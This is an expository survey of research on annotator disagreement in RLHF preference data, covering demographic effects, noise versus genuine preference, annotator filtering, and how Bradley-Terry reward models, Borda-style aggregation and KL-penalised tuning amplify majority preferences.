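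That example is not typical. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators, Homan and colleagues found no clear overall effect of race alone or gender alone after controlling for the other attributes. They did find differences when they combined the two. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely to. A dataset that recorded only race, or only gender, could have missed both patterns. Age also made a clear difference, although the paper's text and one of its figure captions give opposite directions for the effect.

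Using ratings of the 350 DICES conversations, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compared how much members of a demographic group agree with one another and with outsiders. They divided the first by the second, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree equally with both, and a higher ratio suggests a shared point of view. To see whether a ratio could have arisen by chance, they shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and counted how often the random groups gave an equally extreme result. Some groups differed systematically from the rest, both in these data and in a dataset where more than 4,000 people judged whether social media posts were offensive. But the results depend on how one measures agreement. In DICES, Latino annotators were the most consistent group by one standard measure, while White annotators were the most consistent by two others.

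### What a group average says about one person

If groups differ, a person's age, gender, race and education might help predict their judgments. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets, including DICES, in which a total of 2,614 annotators judged how safe, offensive, polite, intimate or positive a text was. The researchers trained a Llama model to predict each judgment from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's four attributes, or from the text plus the annotator's ID number.

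When the same annotators appeared in training and in the test, the attributes improved the predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID brought no further gain. For annotators the model had never seen, the attributes added almost nothing to the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the attributes' improvement came mainly from people with a combination of attributes that nobody else shared. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her attributes identify her as well as an ID does, and the model can learn her personal habits from them. There was no consistent gain for people with common profiles.

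This doesn't contradict the evidence that groups differ. Suppose 1,000 people under 45 and 1,000 older people compare the two answers about car-free streets, and 65% of the younger people and 55% of the older ones prefer answer A, which supports a broad expansion. The uncertainty in that ten-point gap (its standard error) is about two points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

If you had to guess what one of these people chose without knowing their age, your best guess would be A, which is right 60% of the time. Learning their age wouldn't improve your accuracy, because A is the best guess in both groups. If the two groups' figures had been 55% and 45%, knowing the age would have raised your accuracy from 50% to 55%. In either case, age accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's choices, because most of the disagreement is within the age groups.

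This gap is too small to be useful for predicting one person's choice, but it can matter a great deal to a developer. If a million people from each age group received answer A, about 350,000 younger people and 450,000 older people would have preferred B, a difference of 100,000.

A simulation in the PRISM follow-up shows the same contrast between averages and individuals. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and their own description of their values and of how AI should behave, then asked it to rank the participant's four conversations as that person would. It picked the person's actual favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69% of the time. Yet when the researchers combined all the simulated rankings, the four models' overall scores correlated almost perfectly with those from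 real people.

Demographics are more informative when the text concerns the group itself. In the lynching example, guessing "unsafe" for all 48 Black and White annotators would be right for 25 of them, while guessing "unsafe" for the Black annotators and "not unsafe" for the White ones would be right for 32. An advantage like this could easily disappear when averaged over hundreds of conversations about other things. Orlikowski and colleagues' result is also limited because all their annotators were in the United States, the four attributes left out religion and politics, and DICES has so few people that a model could hardly learn what those with a given profile have in common. They note that another research team found demographics more useful than IDs. Annotators in the five datasets never chose between two answers to the same prompt, so the result may not carry over exactly to preference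 pairs.

A developer who recruits annotators to match the population on age, race and gender can learn how those groups lean, if each group is large enough. The pool may still miss part of the population's range of preferences, because most of that range lies within the groups. To find out how much of it the pool covers, the developer would have to ask annotators what they want from a model, as PRISM's survey did.

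## Is disagreement among annotators error or information?

When annotators disagree because they want different things from a model, averaging their answers discards information about users. Disagreement can also come from annotators misreading the question or clicking at random, and a developer loses nothing by removing those answers. An engineer could reasonably suspect that recruiting more kinds of people mostly adds confusion.

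### The case for treating disagreement as noise

Annotators in a more diverse pool agree less often. If 90% of a pool prefers answer A, two members picked at random will make the same choice 82% of the time. If the developer recruits people with other tastes until only 70% prefer A, they will agree only 58% of the time. Agreement is already low in public preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.27 in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and 0.39 in Nvidia's HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

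Some of this disagreement is error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large preference dataset, compared several ways of annotating. On one measure, people working alone matched the project's reference choices 81% of the time, compared with 87% for people working with a language model. On another measure, the gap was only one point. People working alone fell short mainly on tasks with objective answers, where a model with tools can check the facts. Carelessness adds to these errors, as with the contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random.

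Reward models also do worse where people disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators estimate how ten people would split between the two answers in each of 150 pairs. The predictions of a widely used reward model had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the question had one right answer, and 0.57 when it had several. Part of the gap arose because more of the questions with several right answers came from datasets the model was not trained on. On datasets it was trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69.

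Experiments that deliberately corrupt labels show how much error alone can harm a model. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, a reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 84% to 76%. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), flipping 40% of the labels in a dataset from Anthropic lowered the win rate of a model tuned with DPO from 84.5% to 79.6%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that ten more points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when the noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the noise was above 40%.

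Still, most of these losses are modest given how much error there is. If 40% of labels flip at random, a unanimous preference for A still shows up as a 60–40 majority for A, and enough data will reveal it. Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in an annotator's state during the work could produce such errors, which a reward model would learn as if they were preferences.

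### Asking the same person twice

Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about car-free streets, and 70 choose A. Two different pools could produce this result. In a careless pool, everybody prefers A but picks B by mistake 30% of the time. In a divided pool, nobody makes mistakes, but 70 people prefer A and 30 prefer B.

The developer can tell these pools apart only by asking the same person the same question again. With one answer from each person, both pools produce 70% for A, however many people the developer recruits. Agreement between people is also the same in both pools. Two people agree if both choose A (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) or both choose B (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), which makes 58% in either pool.

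| | Careless pool | Divided pool |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 70% | 70% |
| Two different people agree | 58% | 58% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 58% | 100% |

Real annotator pools probably contain both mistakes and differences in taste. If everyone slips with the same probability e, a person asked the same question twice gives the same answer with probability (1 − e)² + e², whichever answer they prefer. The developer can therefore estimate e from the repeats, then estimate how many people really prefer each answer. For example, 68% repeat agreement implies that people slip 20% of the time. If 70% of the first answers were for A, the share s who really prefer A satisfies 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.7, so s is about 83%. More than half of the votes for B would then be slips, but about 17% of people would really prefer B.

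In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points. It also counts a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as inconsistent, although that is a small change. But these people were judging answers to their own questions, and judgments of answers to someone else's questions may well be less stable.

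A repeat test should come late enough for people to forget their first choice, and it should swap the positions of the two answers so that anyone who always clicks on the left contradicts themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did both and also included pairs of identical answers to catch people who weren't reading. Its annotators rated how similar two texts were, rather than choosing the better one. They were consistent with themselves but agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning, much like the divided pool.

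The test can't detect every mistake. Someone who thinks "helpful" means "long" will choose the longer answer both times.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out why annotators disagree by reading the answers. They selected pairs on which annotators preferred opposite answers, excluding those where every preference was slight or tied. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000. The researchers developed ten categories of disagreement from 100 selected pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each.

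| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

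The columns add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several sources of disagreement. One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One answer described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into, both of which are reasonable readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues concluded that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

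The table supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to. The researchers identified plausible reasons for each disagreement but couldn't ask the annotators to explain their choices or judge the pair again. Two models' answers often differ in length, so length would look like a plausible reason even if one annotator had clicked at random. The last category covers errors in the models' answers, which some annotators may have missed and others may have noticed but forgiven, so it doesn't measure annotators' carelessness.

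Some disagreement may arise because annotators have to pick a single answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each question. On 79% of the 107 questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. If the question is when Malaysia became independent, "1957" fits the independence of Malaya and "1963" fits the formation of Malaysia. Two people who accept both answers but may pick only one could choose differently without either making a mistake.

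Chua and colleagues also suggest that these judgments reflect different cultural and historical perspectives, but the 79% isn't evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If those acceptances had been spread randomly across the answers, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

Whatever causes the disagreement, ordinary reward models don't recognise it well. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and compared how far apart they scored the two answers in a pair. One was trained on the annotators' combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, which run from 1 to 5:

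| Pairs of answers | Average gap between the model's scores |
|---|---|
| Nobody preferred the less popular answer | 1.57 |
| Annotators preferred opposite answers | 1.22 |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

When people disagreed about which of two answers was better, the average gap between the answers' scores was about halfway between the gap for clear wins and the gap for ties. When they disagreed strongly, the gap was wider, and closer to the gap for clear wins. A language model tuned on these scores would learn to favour one side of a strongly divided question only somewhat less firmly than it favours the better answer to an easy question.

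### Answers with no preference behind them

Besides making mistakes or holding different stable preferences, annotators may disagree because some of them have no preference until a researcher asks for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers "non-attitudes". People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

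Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One PRISM participant rated the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers also describe measurement artifacts, which occur when people misread the task or understand a word like "helpful" differently. They would reserve pluralistic methods for the remaining answers, the only ones that express settled preferences.

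Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as measurement artifacts. One person rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most ratings lack an underlying preference. The classification also relies on the researchers' view of what anyone could have a preference about, and a person might reasonably like a stock greeting less the third time.

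Wording also affected ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI model are, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of differently worded versions of the same request. In 17% of cases, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

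Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention does not fully explain them. They also accept that inconsistency can be informative. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be reasonable.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If their inconsistency were random noise around a shared opinion, removing them shouldn't shift the ratings in one direction.

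But the 18.6% doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may make harsh annotators look more reliable. Removing annotators at random would also have flipped some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

### Do quality filters remove minorities?

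Filtering out inconsistent annotators doesn't seem to disproportionately remove any particular demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. But their filter shifted the pool towards people who judged requests more harshly. A developer could therefore keep the pool's demographic balance and still lose some of its range of opinion.

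Filters based on agreement with other annotators are riskier, because a minority disagrees with the majority by definition. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers dropped one person whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the remaining five. That person may have been careless or may have had different tastes, and the agreement scores can't show which. Among the five who stayed, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner, so people often differed only about whether one answer was better.

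Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested such filters in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which earlier checks had already identified careless annotators, or spammers. The datasets were DICES and a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The filters often removed people who disagreed and left the spammers in. On DICES, the best filters identified spammers slightly better than doing nothing, but only when they removed a few per cent of annotators. On the survey, no filter ever beat doing nothing. Removing more than about 5% of people generally moved the average answers further from those of the honest annotators.

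The filters failed partly because they are designed to flag erratic behaviour. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. A person who marked every DICES conversation "safe" without reading any of them would match more than 60% of the other judgments, and a thoughtful person with unusual views could easily match fewer. Fleisig and colleagues had only two suitable datasets, and some of the original spammer labels may be wrong, but the risk of removing thoughtful annotators while keeping spammers doesn't depend on the exact figures.

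A repeat test, which asks annotators the same question twice, would keep thoughtful dissenters because they give the same answer both times. It would also keep someone who always says "safe", so it works better for preference pairs, where the developer can swap the answers' positions to catch people who always pick the same one. The test is biased against people with weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model on only the "much better" choices, 291 of 821 judgments, because the slight preferences were so unstable.

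### Separating competence from group differences

Most existing datasets contain no repeat judgments, but they may record which group each annotator belongs to. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use this information to distinguish careless people from groups that see things differently. Their method extends MACE, an older model that assumes each item has one correct label and treats people who often miss it as unreliable. NUTMEG allows each group its own correct label. It assumes that annotations arise as follows:

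1. Each item has one true label for each group. A joke might be "offensive" to one group and "fine" to another.
2. Each annotator has a competence score, which is the probability of making a real effort on any given item.
3. When annotators make an effort, they give their own group's label.
4. Otherwise, they answer according to a personal habit, such as guessing or always clicking "fine".

The program uses only the annotations and each person's group. It searches for the group labels, competence scores and habits that best explain the annotations. Annotators get a low competence score if they keep disagreeing with their own group, but not if they disagree only with other groups.

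Suppose every annotator makes an effort 80% of the time and otherwise guesses between "offensive" and "fine". Each then gives their group's label 90% of the time, because half the guesses also match it. If three people from the majority call a joke fine and two from the minority call it offensive, MACE will probably label it fine and lower its estimates of the two minority annotators' reliability. NUTMEG estimates the minority's label separately. One minority vote for "offensive" gives odds of 9 to 1 that this is the group's label, and two give odds of 81 to 1.

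In simulations with 150 annotators, 20% of them in the minority, NUTMEG's competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.58 for MACE. With five annotations per item, it recovered most of the minority's labels and was still accurate for the majority. Smaller groups needed much more data. Five annotations per item gave 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the pool, but even 15 weren't enough to reach that level when it made up 10%.

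Using real data, Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different demographic groups would judge texts, and tested them on judgments from people who hadn't contributed to the training data. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness judgments better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw annotations. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others.

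NUTMEG's main weakness is its assumption that people in one group disagree only because some of them aren't trying. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that much of the disagreement lies within demographic groups, and NUTMEG would treat a person with stable but unusual tastes as incompetent. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated annotators were built on the same assumption. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real annotations vary in ways that group membership doesn't explain, and suggest grouping people by how they annotate instead of by demographics. They tested NUTMEG on labels for single texts, so its value for preference pairs is still unknown.

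### How noisy are public preference datasets?

Published estimates of label error vary widely between preference datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran five datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look wrong given the patterns in the rest of the data. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong, they would be little better than random. More likely, the preferences are hard to predict from the text, which can happen because voters made mistakes or because they wanted different things.

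Other methods give different estimates of noise for the same data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites estimates of more than 25% for HH-RLHF. For UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that people agreed with 59–68% of the labels and a separate reward model agreed with about 75%. Depending on the measure, the noise in UltraFeedback is 6%, about 25% or as much as 41%.

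These estimates rely on strong assumptions. Pan and colleagues define noise by assuming that each answer has one true score, and their method assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores. Someone who consistently prefers the less popular answer is therefore wrong by definition, and the 30 people who prefer B in the divided pool would look the same as 30 mistakes. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* separates flipped labels from close calls, where two answers are so nearly equal that the choice is almost random, but it also assumes a single true score for each answer. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) acknowledges that no ground truth exists for whether a preference label is correct.

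Researchers therefore often judge a cleaning method by the model it produces. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with the separate reward model's scores improved results on almost all benchmarks. This is good evidence that the removed pairs were unhelpful for those tests, but not that they were mistakes, because scores on a benchmark that favors one kind of answer can rise when preferences for another kind are removed from the training data.

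### Is variation worth keeping for its own sake?

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank describe three stages in how language researchers have treated annotator disagreement. Researchers first discarded it as noise, then used it as a signal to improve their models. Xu and colleagues want them to go further and treat human variation as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. If disagreement is only a useful signal, a developer can drop it whenever it stops improving results. Treating it as worth preserving because it expresses people's different values would give the developer a reason to keep it even when no benchmark improves.

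An AI system can treat disagreement as information and still settle on one answer. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting judges' opinions alongside it. A system could similarly record the views it didn't follow.

Mistakes, however, have no such value. A misclick doesn't express anyone's values, and preserving it doesn't help the person who made it. Xu and colleagues would agree, since they use a definition from Plank (2022), *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, that covers only plausible variation and assumes that people usually give their best judgment. This definition excludes misclicks and misread instructions.

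In practice, it is hard to separate error from real variation, as Xu and colleagues accept. In one of their examples, 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said it follows, 17 said it might or might not be true, and one said it contradicts the first statement. The 17 have a good case, since electronics could be an exception. The single "contradicts" answer could be a slip or an unusual reading, and the label alone doesn't show which. Xu and colleagues say that asking annotators for their reasons helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

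Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having annotators repeat a small set of items instead of all of them. A developer with 100,000 comparisons could repeat 1,000 of them, adding 1% more work, and estimate the rate of repeat agreement to within about three percentage points. This would show how often annotators change their answers, but not which individual votes were mistakes.

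## What does a single reward model learn from a mixed pool?

Even if a developer has dealt with careless annotators and recruited people who really do want different answers, standard training still reduces their disagreement about each answer to a single score. An example with two groups shows how this affects the smaller one.

In the earlier example about car-free streets, answer A favors a broad expansion and answer B favors keeping car access. Group 1 makes up 60% of a hypothetical pool, and its members score A above B by 2. Members of Group 2, the other 40%, score B above A by 4, perhaps because they depend on deliveries. Each person chooses between A and B according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own scores.

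A member of group 1 picks A with probability σ(2), or 88%, and a member of group 2 picks A with probability σ(−4), or 1.8%. The share of all choices that go to A is therefore

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536.

The reward model fits one gap to all these choices. The gap that predicts 53.6% is log(0.536/0.464), or about +0.14, so the model scores A slightly higher than B. But the average of the annotators' own gaps is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B.

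The average favors B while the choices favor A because each choice counts once, however strongly the annotator feels. If group 2's gap doubled to 8, the average would move from −0.4 to −2, but A's share of the choices would only fall from 53.6% to 52.9%. A stronger preference in group 2 can't change the result, since A would still win even if every member of the group picked B every time.

The average assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. It treats a gap of 4, which means that a person picks B 98% of the time, as a preference twice as strong as a gap of 2. But someone could consistently prefer one of two answers without caring much about either. If the assumption is wrong, the figure of −0.4 doesn't measure what the pool wants, and pairwise choices can't provide a better measure.

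Adding annotators doesn't help if the mix stays the same. With 100 people making one choice each, B would come out ahead by chance about one time in five. With 10,000, this would almost never happen, so the model would favour A more reliably.

### Small majorities become large ones

The reinforcement learning stage then widens A's lead. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the tuned model gives A σ(0.14/0.1), or about 81% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the general rule. For two answers, it amounts to

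new odds of A = starting odds × (odds of A in the pool)^(1/β).

The pool's odds here are 1.15 to 1, which raised to the tenth power gives about 4 to 1. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80–20 split in the pool leads the model to give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. At 0.01, even with our 54–46 split, B would appear in fewer than one reply in a million.

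Learning the correct average wouldn't make the model pluralistic either. With a gap of −0.4 and the same β, the tuned model would give A only 2% of the time, so Group 1's preferred answer would be the one that almost vanished.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many projects remove the minority's votes even earlier, by replacing several people's votes with the majority's choice before training. If enough people from our pool judged the pair, the label would almost certainly be A, and the training data would not record that 46% of the votes went to B.

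Amplification is useful when the minority's votes are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues point out that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and that much of this may be random error, which a sharper model would filter out. But sharpening also removes real minority preferences.

If the starting model strongly favours one answer, the tuned model can still favour it even when most of the pool's choices go the other way. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this effect "preference collapse". Suppose the two groups are equal in size, so that 55% of choices favour B, but the starting model gives A 99% of the time. With β = 0.1, the tuned model still gives A 93% of the time.

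### What happens when the mix changes

The table shows how the result depends on group 2's share of the pool, with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities.

| Group 2's share | Choices for A | Fitted gap | Average gap | Replies giving A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.5% | +1.35 | +1.4 | 99.9999% |
| 20% | 70.8% | +0.89 | +0.8 | 99.99% |
| 40% | 53.6% | +0.14 | −0.4 | 81% |
| 50% | 44.9% | −0.20 | −1.0 | 12% |

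The average changes sign when group 2 reaches 33% of the pool, but the fitted gap does not change sign until about 44%. Between these points, the model scores A higher than B although the average favours B.

When group 2's share of the pool is near 44%, small changes in recruitment have large effects. Raising it from 40% to 48% cuts A's share of replies from 81% to 21%. Even large changes have little effect when the share is further from 44%. Doubling group 2 from 10% to 20% still leaves B with only about one reply in 7,000, so a developer could recruit twice as many people from an under-represented group and see no difference in what the model writes.

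*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example in which it matters both who gives the feedback and that the feedback doesn't record how strongly they feel. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms students who need the money.

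### With more answers, the broadly acceptable one wins

In the Pell Grant example, the reward model's input leaves out the annotator's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the input "hidden context". It includes who the annotator is, how they read the instructions and what mood they are in. They proved that standard training combines judgments across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the other answers under comparison. The trained reward model gives higher scores to answers with higher Borda counts.

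The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short version. At the best fit, changing any one answer's score can't improve the predictions, so each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

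With two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three or more it may not be. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Three prefer blue to red and red to green, and two prefer red to green and green to blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But nobody ranks red last, so it is ranked above another colour seven times in total, compared with six for blue, and gets the highest Borda score.

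Training on pooled preferences can favour answers that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Training favours medium summaries, even though long and short ones have higher average scores.

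The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer chose to compare. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which argues for reopening some car-free streets to traffic, and compares every pair equally often. Group 1 scores A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and group 2 scores them at 0, 4 and 2. A still beats B in 53.6% of their direct comparisons, but B beats C more often than A does, because group 2 prefers C to A. B's average win rate is now 67% and A's is 59%, so B gets the higher score even though the annotators and their preferences haven't changed.

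Members of group 1 could reverse this by lying. If they always claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 41% and A would come first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way, which is a well-known weakness of Borda voting.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to test how often the choice of comparisons could affect a Borda ranking. They estimated how people of different political leanings would score each possible reply. Changing how often each reply appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. The comparisons were simulated from survey answers, so the figures show how easily Borda rankings can change but don't measure how often this happens in preference datasets.

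A larger pool can also make it harder for any set of scores to describe the majority's preferences. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each person's ranking is consistent, and no set of scores with one score per answer can reproduce such a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, for general preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the pool grows. Cycles are less of a concern when opinions fall along a single scale, such as how many streets to close.

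Real reward models can depart from the Borda count because they use the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a model rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better. Getting that pair wrong lets the model predict other comparisons more accurately.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, s. The probability that people prefer A to B is then

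Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide range is a sign that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. Once the two sets are combined, the reward model gets no information about which instruction an annotator followed. They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The table shows the version with evenly spaced scores.

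| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 4% | 50% |
| Both, one score | 25% | 68% |
| Both, range of scores | 32% | 66% |
| Both, ranked by the low end of the range | 13% | 66% |

The safety improvement came from ranking answers by a score near the bottom of their predicted range, not from predicting the range alone. This ranking penalises answers that do badly under one of the two instructions. That makes sense for harmful requests, but on a question like car-free streets it might favour vague answers, because any clear position does badly with somebody.

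The test also used two instructions rather than groups of people with different values. Because the method treats the scores of answers A and B as independent, it can learn that both answers divide people, but not that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

In the version that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, choices alone can't show how wide the ranges are, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), who point this out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two labels to each answer, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. The probabilities of meeting the two standards give two equations, enough to solve for the mean and the standard deviation. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward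 models or from language models acting as judges, so the measured disagreement partly depends on those models.

### How much satisfaction can comparisons lose?

Even a perfect method couldn't always find the answer with the highest average score, because pools with different average scores can produce the same split of choices. If everyone in the pool scored A above B by 0.14, 53.6% of choices would favour A. The same percentage favours A in our divided pool, where A scores 0.4 below B on average.

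Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can lower the average score. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average score divided by the average score of the model it produces, for the population where that ratio is largest. In our example, if each group's less-liked answer counts as zero, A averages 1.2 and B averages 1.6, so a model that always gave A would have a ratio of 1.6/1.2, or about 1.33.

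Their analysis puts everyone's scores, u, between 0 and 1 and assumes that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). The number k measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

If people pick their least favourite answer over their favourite in 1% of comparisons, k is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. In the worst case, even the best method may achieve only 43% of the highest possible average.

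The proof constructs a population whose choices give no information about which answer has the highest average score. Suppose 19% of people score one special answer 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 81% score the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. With k = 4.6, the minority's near-certain choices almost exactly balance the majority's weaker preferences, and adjusting the groups' sizes slightly makes every comparison split 50–50. The special answer's average score is about 2.3 times that of any other, but a developer who sees only the choices would have to guess which answer it is.

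Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, standard training always has a distortion above the limit D but never above D², which is about 5.5 when k is 4.6. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with k. This can happen when annotators mostly compare answers with one that the starting model rarely gives. The reward model then learns how each answer compares with that rare one, but the tuned model mainly has to choose among the others.

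An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit D with or without the penalty. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved the guarantee by bounding the logistic curve above and below with two straight lines. A straight line preserves averages, so a bound on win rates becomes a bound on average scores.

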